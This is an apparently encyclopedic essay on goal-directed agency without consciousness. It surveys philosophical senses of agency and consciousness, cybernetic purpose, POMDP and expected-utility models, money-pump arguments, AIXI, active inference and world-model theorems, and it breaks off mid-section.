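# Agency without consciousness: formal models of goal-directed behaviour

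## What do agency, goals and consciousness mean here?

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that can act. Philosophers have mostly studied the agency of people, who act for reasons and usually know what they are doing. Economists, engineers and artificial intelligence researchers often use the word in a less demanding sense, for a system that selects its actions for their effect on some objective. An objective, also called a utility function, is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. This definition does not mention experience, and some philosophers and scientists conclude that a system could pursue goals, plan and learn without any conscious experience. Others reply that such a system does not really act. Much of this disagreement comes from words that have several meanings.

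A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, turns the heater on below a set point and turns it off above that point. It has one measurement, two outputs and a fixed rule linking them. A chess program holds a description of the whole board. It works out positions that could follow from each legal move, scores them and plays the move with the best score, so its next action depends on possible futures, most of which never happen. A person can do some of this, less accurately, and can also resign to catch a train, or give up chess.

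The systems in this series differ in several ways, not just in the amount of one quantity. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that can vary separately: representing the surroundings, oneself and the available behaviours; having goals and devoting resources to them; attaching expected values to behaviours; choosing by those values; planning and monitoring sequences of actions; learning from the gap between expectation and result; and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch, which is similar to a thermostat, has little beyond a fixed response to a stimulus. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the dust has several of the capacities to a modest degree. So does a sponge larva, which swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either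 is an agent. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, goes much further in learning and evaluation, but only within board games. People stand out for their range and for revising their final goals as well as the means to them.

None of the seven capacities is a capacity to feel. Affect appears only in a further list of what more sophisticated agents have, alongside episodic memory and self-regulation by norms. Experience does not appear to grow steadily along the series, although the thermostat presumably feels nothing and the person certainly feels something. The chess program plays better than any human, but few people think it feels more than the thermostat does.

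### Three senses of "agent"

The broadest definition of an agent in common use comes from artificial intelligence. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The lecture slides in Hacettepe University's *Intelligent Agents* count thermostats as agents, and describe an agent's behaviour mathematically as a function from the history of its perceptions to an action. This definition excludes almost nothing. Gini (2019) observes in *Introduction to Intelligent Agents* that if sensing is just input and acting is just output, every program is an agent.

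The formal models use the narrower goal sense, which requires that a system's actions be selected for their effects. A program that prints the date whenever someone presses a key has inputs and outputs but no objective, while a chess program selects moves for their effect on the game's result. The thermostat is a borderline case because it returns the room to the set temperature after someone opens a window, but its designer did all the selecting in advance.

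Some writers require more than this, but not beliefs or experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a minimal agent must regulate its own exchange with its environment and sustain itself through metabolism. On their account, bacteria qualify but present-day machines do not.

Most philosophers of action have had a stronger notion in mind, intentional action, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. Both hold that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose that someone turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. She did not mean to alert anyone, but alerting the burglar is still something she did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which she did mean to do. Acting intentionally is acting for a reason, and a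 reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. She wanted to see and believed that the switch would help.

Davidson further argued that the reason for an action is also its cause, and this is now the standard theory of action. A movement is an intentional action when the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions make sense of it and cause it in the right way. The right way is hard to specify. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the weight and danger of another man on his rope. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands slacken. He has not acted, even though his state of mind caused the movement it called for. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what goes wrong, but this remains the theory's most persistent problem.

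The standard theory explains intentional agency in terms of functional organisation, meaning which states would cause which movements and how. It leaves open whether those states are conscious. Davidson thought that a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste need not be aware of the relevant attitudes at the time, as long as he would have reasoned from them to the action if he had been aware of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers would accept that all human action might be like this. Those who reject it rarely specify how much awareness they require, or what kind.

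Whether the chess program acts intentionally depends on what it takes to have a belief. Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, one may treat a system as a rational believer when doing so predicts its behaviour, so the program easily qualifies. Most defenders of the standard theory require internal states that really represent the world, and Davidson also required language. Current arguments about AI involve the same difference. At a May 2026 symposium recorded in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that large language models are agents, arguing that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The AI researcher Tegan Maharaj treated agency as a matter of degree, with long-term planning and flexible behaviour among its signs. Hattiangadi was applying the intentional sense and Maharaj something close to the goal sense, so they could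 agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

Psychologists also use the phrase "sense of agency" for the feeling of doing something and being in control of it. One influential explanation is that the motor system uses copies of its own commands to predict the coming movement, then compares the prediction with feedback from the senses. On this explanation, a match produces the feeling and a mismatch disrupts it. Researchers now think this is only part of the explanation, because people also interpret their actions afterwards, sometimes wrongly. The psychologist Daniel Wegner gathered evidence that either the feeling of agency or its exercise can occur without the other. Conscious intentions could still cause actions in ordinary cases, but the evidence does make feeling like an agent a poor definition of being one. Anscombe's claim that people know their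 own actions without observing them is a different point, and a possible objection to any account that describes agency only from the outside.

### Kinds of consciousness

"Consciousness" also has more than one meaning. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called it a mongrel concept and separated two main strands. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, also called "subjective experience". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with tasting coffee or having a toothache. Block conceded that he could not define this without circularity and could only point to examples.

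A state is access-conscious when its content is available for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block treated availability for speech as the least important of these conditions because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees could have access-conscious states. A state is access-conscious because of what its content can do in the rest of the system, whereas Block took phenomenal consciousness to be distinct from any such functional property.

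Block's main example was blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they guess well. They do not use the information unprompted. In an example from the psychologist Anthony Marcel, a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Many writers inferred that consciousness must have the function of making information available for rational action. Block replied that these patients lack access as well as, apparently, experience, and that this function obviously belongs to access. Experience may still help to make access possible, but blindsight alone does not show that it does.

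To separate access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, he imagined a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself, so that knowledge of what is in his blind area comes to mind without any visual experience. His visual state would then involve access without phenomenal consciousness. Nobody seems to have found such a patient. He illustrated the reverse case with a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On his reading, the person heard the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. He admitted that the example rests on introspection, and a sceptic can answer that the person at noon merely infers an earlier experience.

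This matters for agency because a system that uses a representation of its situation to choose actions already has a little of what access involves. The chess program's description of the board is available for choosing moves, though for nothing else. The claim that agency requires consciousness is therefore close to a truism if "consciousness" means a minimal form of access, but highly contentious if it means experience. However, Block's two concepts could turn out to refer to the same thing. He named access as a good candidate for anyone who hopes to reduce phenomenal consciousness to something functional. If that reduction succeeded, a sufficiently capable agent would have experience whether or not the definition of agency required it.

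Self-consciousness, which is different again, means having a concept of oneself and being able to think with it. Chimpanzees aged seven to fifteen that wake with a painted spot on the forehead usually try to wipe it off when they see themselves in a mirror, but monkeys do not. Block thought this might be a test of self-consciousness, but insisted that monkeys feel pain whatever the result. Having a model of oneself does not guarantee experience either, since an ordinary laptop can scan its own states.

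### Purpose defined by feedback

In 1917 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry discussed the idea that purpose can be defined from the outside, using the thermostat and the steam engine governor as examples. An influential version of the idea came out of research during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy plane would be by the time an anti-aircraft shell arrived. Wiener and Bigelow wrote an essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces that essay to the work on the device.

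In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study an object through its inputs and outputs, leaving its inner structure aside. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, and called it active if the thing itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback. In such behaviour, the system's output at each moment depends on the error *g* − *x*, where *g* is the goal state and *x* the present state, in a way that reduces the error. Some of these systems also predict. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba only follows the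 source that attracts it.

On this account, a clock has no purpose of its own, even though its owner has a use for it, because its movement has no final condition to arrive at. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have a purpose of its own, and by the same reasoning so does a thermostat. The torpedo's present error steers it, so explaining its behaviour doesn't require a cause in the future. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, corrects harder the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same growing swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum who try to carry a glass of water to the mouth, and suggested that the cerebellum controls feedback in purposeful movement.

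"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" bases the concept of purpose on the awareness of "voluntary activity". In its example, a person who lifts a glass chooses a purpose, and the muscles follow. But its classification of behaviour does not depend on this awareness. People may well have got the idea of purpose from their own experience of acting, just as they may have got the idea of force from pushing and pulling, but it would not follow that everything with a purpose has that experience.

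The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every step, as Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. He pointed out that a motionless object among moving ones is behaving, by the essay's definition of behaviour. His worry about goals was more damaging. An observer who sees a machine end up somewhere could call almost any end state its goal, and seems able to pick the right one only by borrowing human purposes. Failure is also a problem for the essay's account of goals. If the torpedo's goal is a relation to its target, then a torpedo fired into an empty sea has nothing to be related to, although its mechanism is working exactly as before.

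He found that belief and desire were missing. He went on to propose that purposeful behaviour comes from an agent that desires some outcome and believes the behaviour will help bring it about. But the agent need not feel the desire, and the belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, though he had never thought about it. So even this critic, who required purposeful things to have minds in the intentional sense, did not require them to have experiences.

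### Three claims in one sentence

"Agency does not require experience" can be a claim about definitions. In the goal sense of agency, it is true by definition, but this proves little because anyone may define a word as they like. The definitional question worth arguing about is whether this sense captures what people want from the word "agent" for purposes such as assigning responsibility or assessing danger. The evidence for answering it is how people use the concept and what they need it for.

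Agency without consciousness can also be a claim about what is possible, which a definition of agency can't settle. The definition of an animal with a heart doesn't mention kidneys, but whether an animal could live with a heart and no kidneys is a question for physiology. The modest version of the claim is that some agent could lack experience, and a single unfeeling chess program would be enough to establish it. The ambitious version is that every form of agency, including the human form, could exist without experience. That would require something like the robot Block describes, which is computationally identical to a person but has no phenomenal consciousness. Block thinks such a robot is conceptually possible but admits that this is very controversial. He adds that too little is known about phenomenal consciousness to judge whether something else could serve the same function. Only a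 theory of consciousness could show whether the laws of nature allow such a robot, since thought experiments bear on what is conceivable.

The third claim is that a particular actual system, such as a bacterium, a program or a person acting out of habit, pursues a goal without experience. Supporting it requires evidence that the system pursues the goal and separate evidence that it feels nothing. The second is much harder to get. Maharaj made this point at the symposium that Facal records, saying that researchers can tie agency to observable features but that consciousness has no widely accepted computational equivalent.

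Proof that an actual agent lacks experience would settle the modest claim that such agents are possible, but showing that they are possible would not prove that any exist. Even the ambitious claim would leave open what experience does in the creatures that have it. Block compares phenomenal consciousness to the water in a hydraulic computer. An electrical machine might carry out the same computations without water, but it doesn't follow that the water in the hydraulic one does nothing.

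## How is an agent with one objective and a world model defined mathematically?

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard mathematical model of an agent in the goal sense. It consists of a world that changes step by step, an agent that sees only part of that world, and a score that the agent chooses actions to maximise on average. The model came from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) helped bring it into artificial intelligence, using the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a junction and one corridor looks much like another, so it has to work out where it probably is as well as where to go.

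### The parts of the model

At each step the world is in a state *z* that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation *x*, which has probability *p*(*x* | *z*) when the state is *z*, and chooses an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state *z*′ with probability *T*(*z*′ | *z*, *a*). The observation rule *p* and the transition rule *T* make up the agent's world model. The model is Markov, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include any part of the past that still matters.

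The agent keeps a belief state *b*, which gives a probability to each possible state of the world. After each action and observation it uses the transition rule to work out where the world has probably gone, then applies Bayes's rule to favour the states that make the new observation likely:

*b*′(*z*′) = *p*(*x* | *z*′) × Σ *T*(*z*′ | *z*, *a*) *b*(*z*) ÷ *P*(*x*)

The sum runs over all the old states *z*. Dividing by *P*(*x*), the probability the agent gave the observation beforehand, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the others all look the same. The agent starts out equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. It does not see the goal, which rules out square 3, and its probabilities for the other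 three squares become 10%, 45% and 45%. After another attempt with the same result, they are about 10%, 16% and 74%.

The objective is a utility function *u*(*τ*), which gives a number to each complete course of events *τ*. Very often it is just a sum of rewards, one for each step. A policy *π* gives the odds of each action after any history of observations and actions. Given the world model, each policy makes some courses of events likely and others unlikely, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility:

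*π*\* = arg max E[*u*(*τ*)]

All these expectations come from the agent's model, which may be wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a pizza drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address. The drone's objective is harmless, but it sets the pizza down in traffic because its map is wrong. In this formalism, an agent has a world model by definition. Whether every competent system must contain one is a separate question.

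### Two doors

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, with equal odds. Opening the correct door scores +1 and opening the wrong one scores −1. Before opening a door, the agent may listen once to a clue that points to the correct door 80% of the time. Listening subtracts 0.1 from the score.

Opening either door at once is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the agent listens and the clue points left, Bayes's rule gives the left door a probability of (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. Opening it is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the same goes for the right door if the clue points right. After subtracting the 0.1 penalty, listening is worth 0.5, so the best policy is to listen and then follow the clue.

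The objective contains no reward for knowledge itself, so listening helps only because it can change which door the agent opens. An agent that starts out 90% sure of the left door would still favour it after a clue pointing right, so listening only lowers its expected reward by 0.1. The break-even point is 75%, where opening the favoured door at once is worth 0.5, the same as listening first.

The example simplifies the "tiger problem" of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening that door loses 100 points, and opening the other gains 10. The agent can listen for the tiger as often as it likes, losing 1 point each time, and what it hears is right 85% of the time. Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. If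 listening is right only 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five. An agent can follow this policy with a counter and no probabilities, because whoever worked out the policy has already done the Bayesian calculation, much as the thermostat's designer selected its actions in advance.

### Where the utilities come from

The scores in the two-door game were simply stipulated. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that under certain conditions an agent's preferences determine such numbers. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms:

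- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other or better.
- Transitivity: if *L* is at least as good as *M*, and *M* is at least as good as *N*, then *L* is at least as good as *N*.
- Independence: if the agent prefers *L* to *M*, it also prefers a mixture of *L* with any third lottery to the same mixture of *M* with that lottery.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, then some mixture of *L* and *N* is better than *M*, and some other mixture of them is worse than *M*.

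An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent finds *L* at least as good as *M* exactly when

Σ *L*(*ω*) *u*(*ω*) ≥ Σ *M*(*ω*) *u*(*ω*),

where the sums run over the outcomes *ω*. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, as with temperature scales. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, an outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst has utility 0.7. The agent need not calculate any of this. It only has to choose as if it did.

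The theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to satisfy the axioms. The usual reason is that agents who violate them can be exploited. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges 20 dollars for each swap, and after three swaps the academic has the original contract back and is 60 dollars poorer. An academic who foresaw this would stop partway, so Gustafsson has the dean ask for the money at the start. If the academic refuses to pay to keep A, the dean will offer B, and if the academic refuses B, the dean will offer C. The academic would swap A for C at the last stage, so the choice at the stage before is really between B and C, and the academic would take B. The choice at the start is therefore between paying a little to keep A and ending up with B. The academic pays, although refusing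 every offer would have kept A for free.

Gustafsson gives arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) objects to how AI safety researchers use such arguments. They often cite theorems as proof that any agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to choose something worse by its own preferences, but Thornley examined the theorems and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation, and the complete class theorem, which does concern inferior policies, assumes completeness and transitivity.

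Completeness is the weak point. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it may well not. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An exploiter could try to get her to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since neither swap goes against her preferences. She can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. According to Thornley, this rule blocks every money pump aimed at completeness and, if she can foresee the offers, never makes her act against a preference. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to her either.

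Gustafsson's case depends on the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice. An agent that takes its past refusals into account breaks this principle. The principle has some appeal as a standard of rationality, because an agent can't bring back a past offer. But it has much less force against Thornley, who is disputing a prediction about what advanced machines will be like. A policy in a POMDP already depends on the whole history, so a rule that uses past refusals is as easy to write as any other. *Why not subagents* defends the prediction differently, arguing that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. Thornley replied that the argument covers only agents that judge each trade without looking ahead. Exploitation does seem to be a good reason to expect few cycles in the preferences of agents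 that have to compete, but having few cycles is a much weaker condition than having a single utility function.

### Does everything maximise something?

If "agent" means anything that maximises some utility function, then everything is an agent, including a stone, a thermostat and a person who keeps making the same mistake. For any policy, we can define a utility function *u* that is 1 for every course of events in which each action is one that the policy allows, and 0 for the rest. The policy then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible.

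The money-pump argument faces a version of this problem. The academic could say that "contract A minus 20 dollars" and "A minus 20 dollars when I could have had A for nothing" are different outcomes with different places in the ranking. If we distinguish outcomes finely enough, no sequence of choices is inconsistent. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This works only if we already know which differences it is reasonable to care about, and the axioms don't specify them.

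When describing agents, we can avoid this problem by restricting the utility function before looking at the behaviour. In the two-door game, *u* depends only on whether the agent finds the prize and what it pays for the clue. The claim that the agent maximises *u* is then testable. For example, it implies that the agent should stop listening if the price of the clue rises to 0.7. But the stone's made-up function fits whatever the stone has done, and we can't use it to predict what the stone will do in a new situation unless we already know the stone's policy.

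### AIXI, the limiting case

A POMDP agent starts with a particular world model. Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, dropped that assumption by combining decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives every computable hypothesis some weight and simpler ones more. The result is an idealised agent now known as AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines it in one line, which is easier to read split in two:

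*aₖ* = arg max(*aₖ*) Σ(*oₖrₖ*) … max(*aₘ*) Σ(*oₘrₘ*) [*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] × *w*

*w* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), over all programs *q* with *U*(*q*, *a₁*…*aₘ*) = *o₁r₁*…*oₘrₘ*

At step *k* the agent takes action *aₖ* and receives an observation *oₖ* and a reward *rₖ*. Its life ends at step *m*. Each program *q* is a hypothesis about the world. Run on a universal computer *U*, it takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The program's length in bits is ℓ(*q*), and each extra bit halves its weight. AIXI learns by dropping programs from the sum when they conflict with what it has seen so far. The upper line is a plan for the rest of its life. At every future step, AIXI takes the maximum over its own actions and the weighted average over the observations and rewards that might follow. A chess program searches in a similar way, but uses the opponent's best reply instead of the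 average.

Hutter argued that most features of intelligence, including planning, generalisation and creativity, should follow from this formula, though he left the question of AIXI's consciousness to philosophers. He and Shane Legg also based a measure of intelligence on the formula. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that an agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more, and that AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. The ranking depends on which universal computer is chosen, because a program that is short on one can be long on another.

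No computer can run AIXI. Finding the weights would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will eventually print a given sequence, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish. Hutter described AIXI's actions as computable only in the limit, meaning that a machine could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but could never tell that it had got there. The exact version may be even harder to compute than that. Computers can run cruder versions, one of which learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes making the scheme computable in another way, by giving less weight to worlds that take longer to compute.

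AIXI also stands outside its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change them. Nothing that happens in AIXI's world can alter its policy. A real robot, by contrast, runs on hardware that can overheat, and people can reprogram it. Assuming that the agent is outside its world also causes trouble when there are two such agents, because AIXI considers only computable worlds and a world containing another AIXI is not computable. The true world is therefore missing from its hypotheses, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that guarantees relying on its inclusion then no longer apply.

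The obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions and everything else as a single stream of events. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent in a very simple world, where the reward at each step copies the agent's last action. They proved that for some adversarial sequences of actions, the agent never learns this pattern. The agent might never produce such a sequence, so how it would perform in practice is still unknown. They prefer a version that uses "reflective oracles", which let an agent reason about worlds containing agents as powerful as itself, but this version still assumes unlimited computing power.

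### Goals as predictions

Active inference is a rival model that came out of theoretical neuroscience. It keeps the hidden states, observations and actions of a POMDP but has no separate utility function. The goal is a probability distribution *g* over observations, which gives high probability to those the agent is set up to seek. In Levine's example, a creature's *g* gives almost all the probability to a normal body temperature, so getting chilled would count as a surprise, which the creature prevents by wearing a coat.

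An active inference agent approximates Bayesian updating, because the exact calculation requires a sum over every possible state, which is infeasible in a large world. The agent searches a limited family of distributions for the belief *q* with the lowest variational free energy, which equals the gap between *q* and the exact Bayesian answer plus the surprise of the observation. The surprise doesn't depend on *q*, so choosing a *q* with lower free energy brings it closer to the exact answer. If the family contains every distribution, the search gives the same result as Bayes's rule.

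To choose a policy, the agent minimises expected free energy:

*F*(*π*) = Σ E[−log *g*(*xₜ*)] − Σ *I*(*zₜ*; *xₜ*)

Both sums run over time steps. The term −log *g*(*xₜ*) is the surprise of an observation measured against the goal. If *u* = Σ log *g*(*xₜ*), minimising that part alone is the same as maximising expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility on single observations can be written as log *g* plus a constant. In the two-door game, *g* makes finding the prize (+1) *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable as finding nothing (−1). This equivalence covers only objectives that add up over time and depend on what the agent observes. For example, it leaves out a mother's goal that her son be safe, which is different from a goal that she keep getting reassuring messages.

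The other term, *I*(*zₜ*; *xₜ*), is the mutual information between the hidden state and the coming observation. It measures how much the agent expects the observation to reduce its uncertainty about the state. According to *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), removing this term leaves ordinary expected utility, while removing the preferences leaves an agent that only seeks information. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the whole expression also equals risk plus ambiguity. Risk is how far the expected observations diverge from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how noisy observations remain even when the state is known.

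The information term can stand in for planning. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, put a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. A cue at the bottom shows which arm has the cheese. The agent could look only one step ahead, so it could not work out that the cue would lead to the cheese. It still favours the cue, because the cue provides one bit of information. A utility maximiser that looks only one step ahead would do badly in the two-door game. It would open a door at random, because opening a door is worth 0 on average and listening is worth −0.1. An active inference agent with the same limit listens, because the clue carries about 0.19 units of information (in natural logarithms), which outweighs the loss of 0.1.

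This depends on details that should not matter. Multiplying every score in the game by ten does not change the full POMDP agent's behaviour, because utilities have no fixed unit. But the short-sighted active inference agent now loses 1 point by listening and still gains only 0.19 units of information, so it stops listening. The way the modeller describes the hidden states matters too. Wilson and colleagues treat both arms of the maze as leading to a single state, so entering one brings no information. If the two-door model still keeps track of where the prize was after a door is open, then opening a door reveals the location and gains the agent 0.69 units of information. The agent would therefore open one immediately, although the knowledge is useless by then. Wilson and colleagues propose counting only information about the things the agent has preferences over, but that would not help here,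 because the agent has preferences over the prize.

*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) questions how distinctive the theory is. Bayesian theories already described agents that choose the most informative action. Under the version of expected free energy it examines, an active inference agent makes the same choices only when its beliefs are exact and each policy leads to fixed observations. Otherwise, the agent also favours observations it can predict.

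The best-known objection to this approach is based on a leaning of that sort. If a creature acts to minimise surprise, it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected will happen. The reply is that surprise is measured against *g*, not against what the creature expects to see. A hungry animal in a dark room correctly predicts that it will find no food, but *g* gives that observation a low probability, so the room scores badly. Once the animal knows the room, it also has almost nothing left to learn there, so I(*z*; *x*) is close to zero. The reply succeeds, but it gives up the theory's most striking claim, that prediction alone can produce goals. The animal's needs have to be in *g* from the start, as they would be in a utility function.

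### What a single objective leaves out

A single utility function cannot represent preferential gaps, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked. This matters when a machine learns someone's objective from her choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to such a machine. She may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and the machine will treat the change as an error.

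Finite utilities also cannot express strict priorities. For example, a pharmacist might hold that no saving of money justifies any increase in the risk of a fatal mistake, which violates the continuity axiom. Benavoli and colleagues instead use ranked lists of utilities, where the agent consults the second only to break ties in the first. They recommend this for instructions that an AI system should never trade away. But exact ties are rare. Nearly everything a pharmacist does has some tiny effect on the risk of a fatal mistake, so an agent that followed the ranking literally would hardly ever consider money.

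Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, usually assumes that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, which the POMDP model does not require. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that not every meaningful task fits this form. For example, a robot might go back and forth between two rooms, lighting either a red or a blue lamp in each, with the task of using a different colour in each room. Suppose that both ways of doing this earn the highest possible total reward. Then both colours must be best in each room, so lighting red in both earns just as much, even though it fails the task. This can be fixed by adding the last colour used to the description of the state, or by using a utility function over whole courses of events.

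Even that can't represent some preferences. A father with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two results, so it can't be higher than both, and his preference violates the independence axiom. Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of whole probability distributions over experiences, which can represent his preference. A defender of expected utility could say instead that "she got the sweet after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "she got the sweet". That is sensible in the case of fairness, but it relies on the same freedom to redescribe outcomes that allowed the stone to count as a maximiser.

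## Must a system that reliably reaches goals contain a model of its world?

Cyberneticians and roboticists have disagreed about whether a system needs a world model to reach its goals reliably. Several theorems since 2024 have made the question more precise, and they suggest that the answer depends on the range of goals the system can reach. A thermostat with one goal in fixed surroundings can do without a model, but if a system can reach many long and varied goals, an observer can work out how its world behaves from the choices it makes.

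### Regulators and robots

In 1970 Roger Conant and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it has the lowest possible entropy, and is no more complicated than necessary. Conant and Ashby proved that such a regulator always gives the same response to the same state. If it chose at random between two responses with different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the one with the more common outcome. If the two responses had the same outcome, it could drop one and be simpler. The regulator therefore maps each state to a single response, and Conant and Ashby called this map a model.

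The title of Conant and Ashby's paper greatly overstates its result. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the map from states to actions could assign the same action to every state. Suppose a regulator has to keep a lamp's brightness steady while the weather changes. Leaving the switch alone does this perfectly, so on Conant and Ashby's terms a regulator that does nothing is a model of the weather. Low entropy in the outcome also isn't the same as success, since a room that stays at 5°C is as predictable as one that stays at 20°C.

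Control engineers have a stronger result for a narrower class of machines. The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, concerns linear controllers that must remove all error despite a persistent disturbance, even when the machinery differs slightly from its specification. Such a controller must include a mechanism that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. If a car's cruise control sets the throttle only by the present error in speed, the car goes slightly too slowly on a long hill, because the extra throttle it needs is applied only while there is an error. Engineers therefore add a component that accumulates past errors and keeps the extra throttle on after the error has gone. This component can hold any constant value, so it can match any constant slope. A disturbance that oscillates at a known frequency requires an oscillator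 of the same frequency. In each case, part of the controller corresponds to something outside it, but reproduces only the form of the disturbance. Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the classical results on regulation apply to specialised problems and exactly optimal solutions.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991), arguing that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again doesn't need to store a description of what it saw. Brooks built robots out of layers that linked sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer avoided obstacles and another made the robot wander, with no central map or planner to coordinate them. Richens and colleagues think later programs have largely supported Brooks, because many that learned without an explicit model handle a wide range of tasks. But they also cite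 growing evidence that such programs learn models implicitly, so a program may contain a model even if its designer didn't include one.

### Changing the world and watching the choice

Levine tests the thermostat by connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. The thermostat reaches its goal only while the machinery around it stays the same. To keep the room warm after any such rewiring, a device would have to respond to how its output affects the temperature.

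Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their agent faces many versions of an environment, each produced by an intervention, which sets or alters some variable from outside. The agent knows which intervention is in force and chooses a policy for it. To do this, the agent needs a causal model, which covers the effects of changing variables as well as the correlations between them. In Levine's example, smoke is good evidence of fire, but turning on a smoke machine doesn't start a fire.

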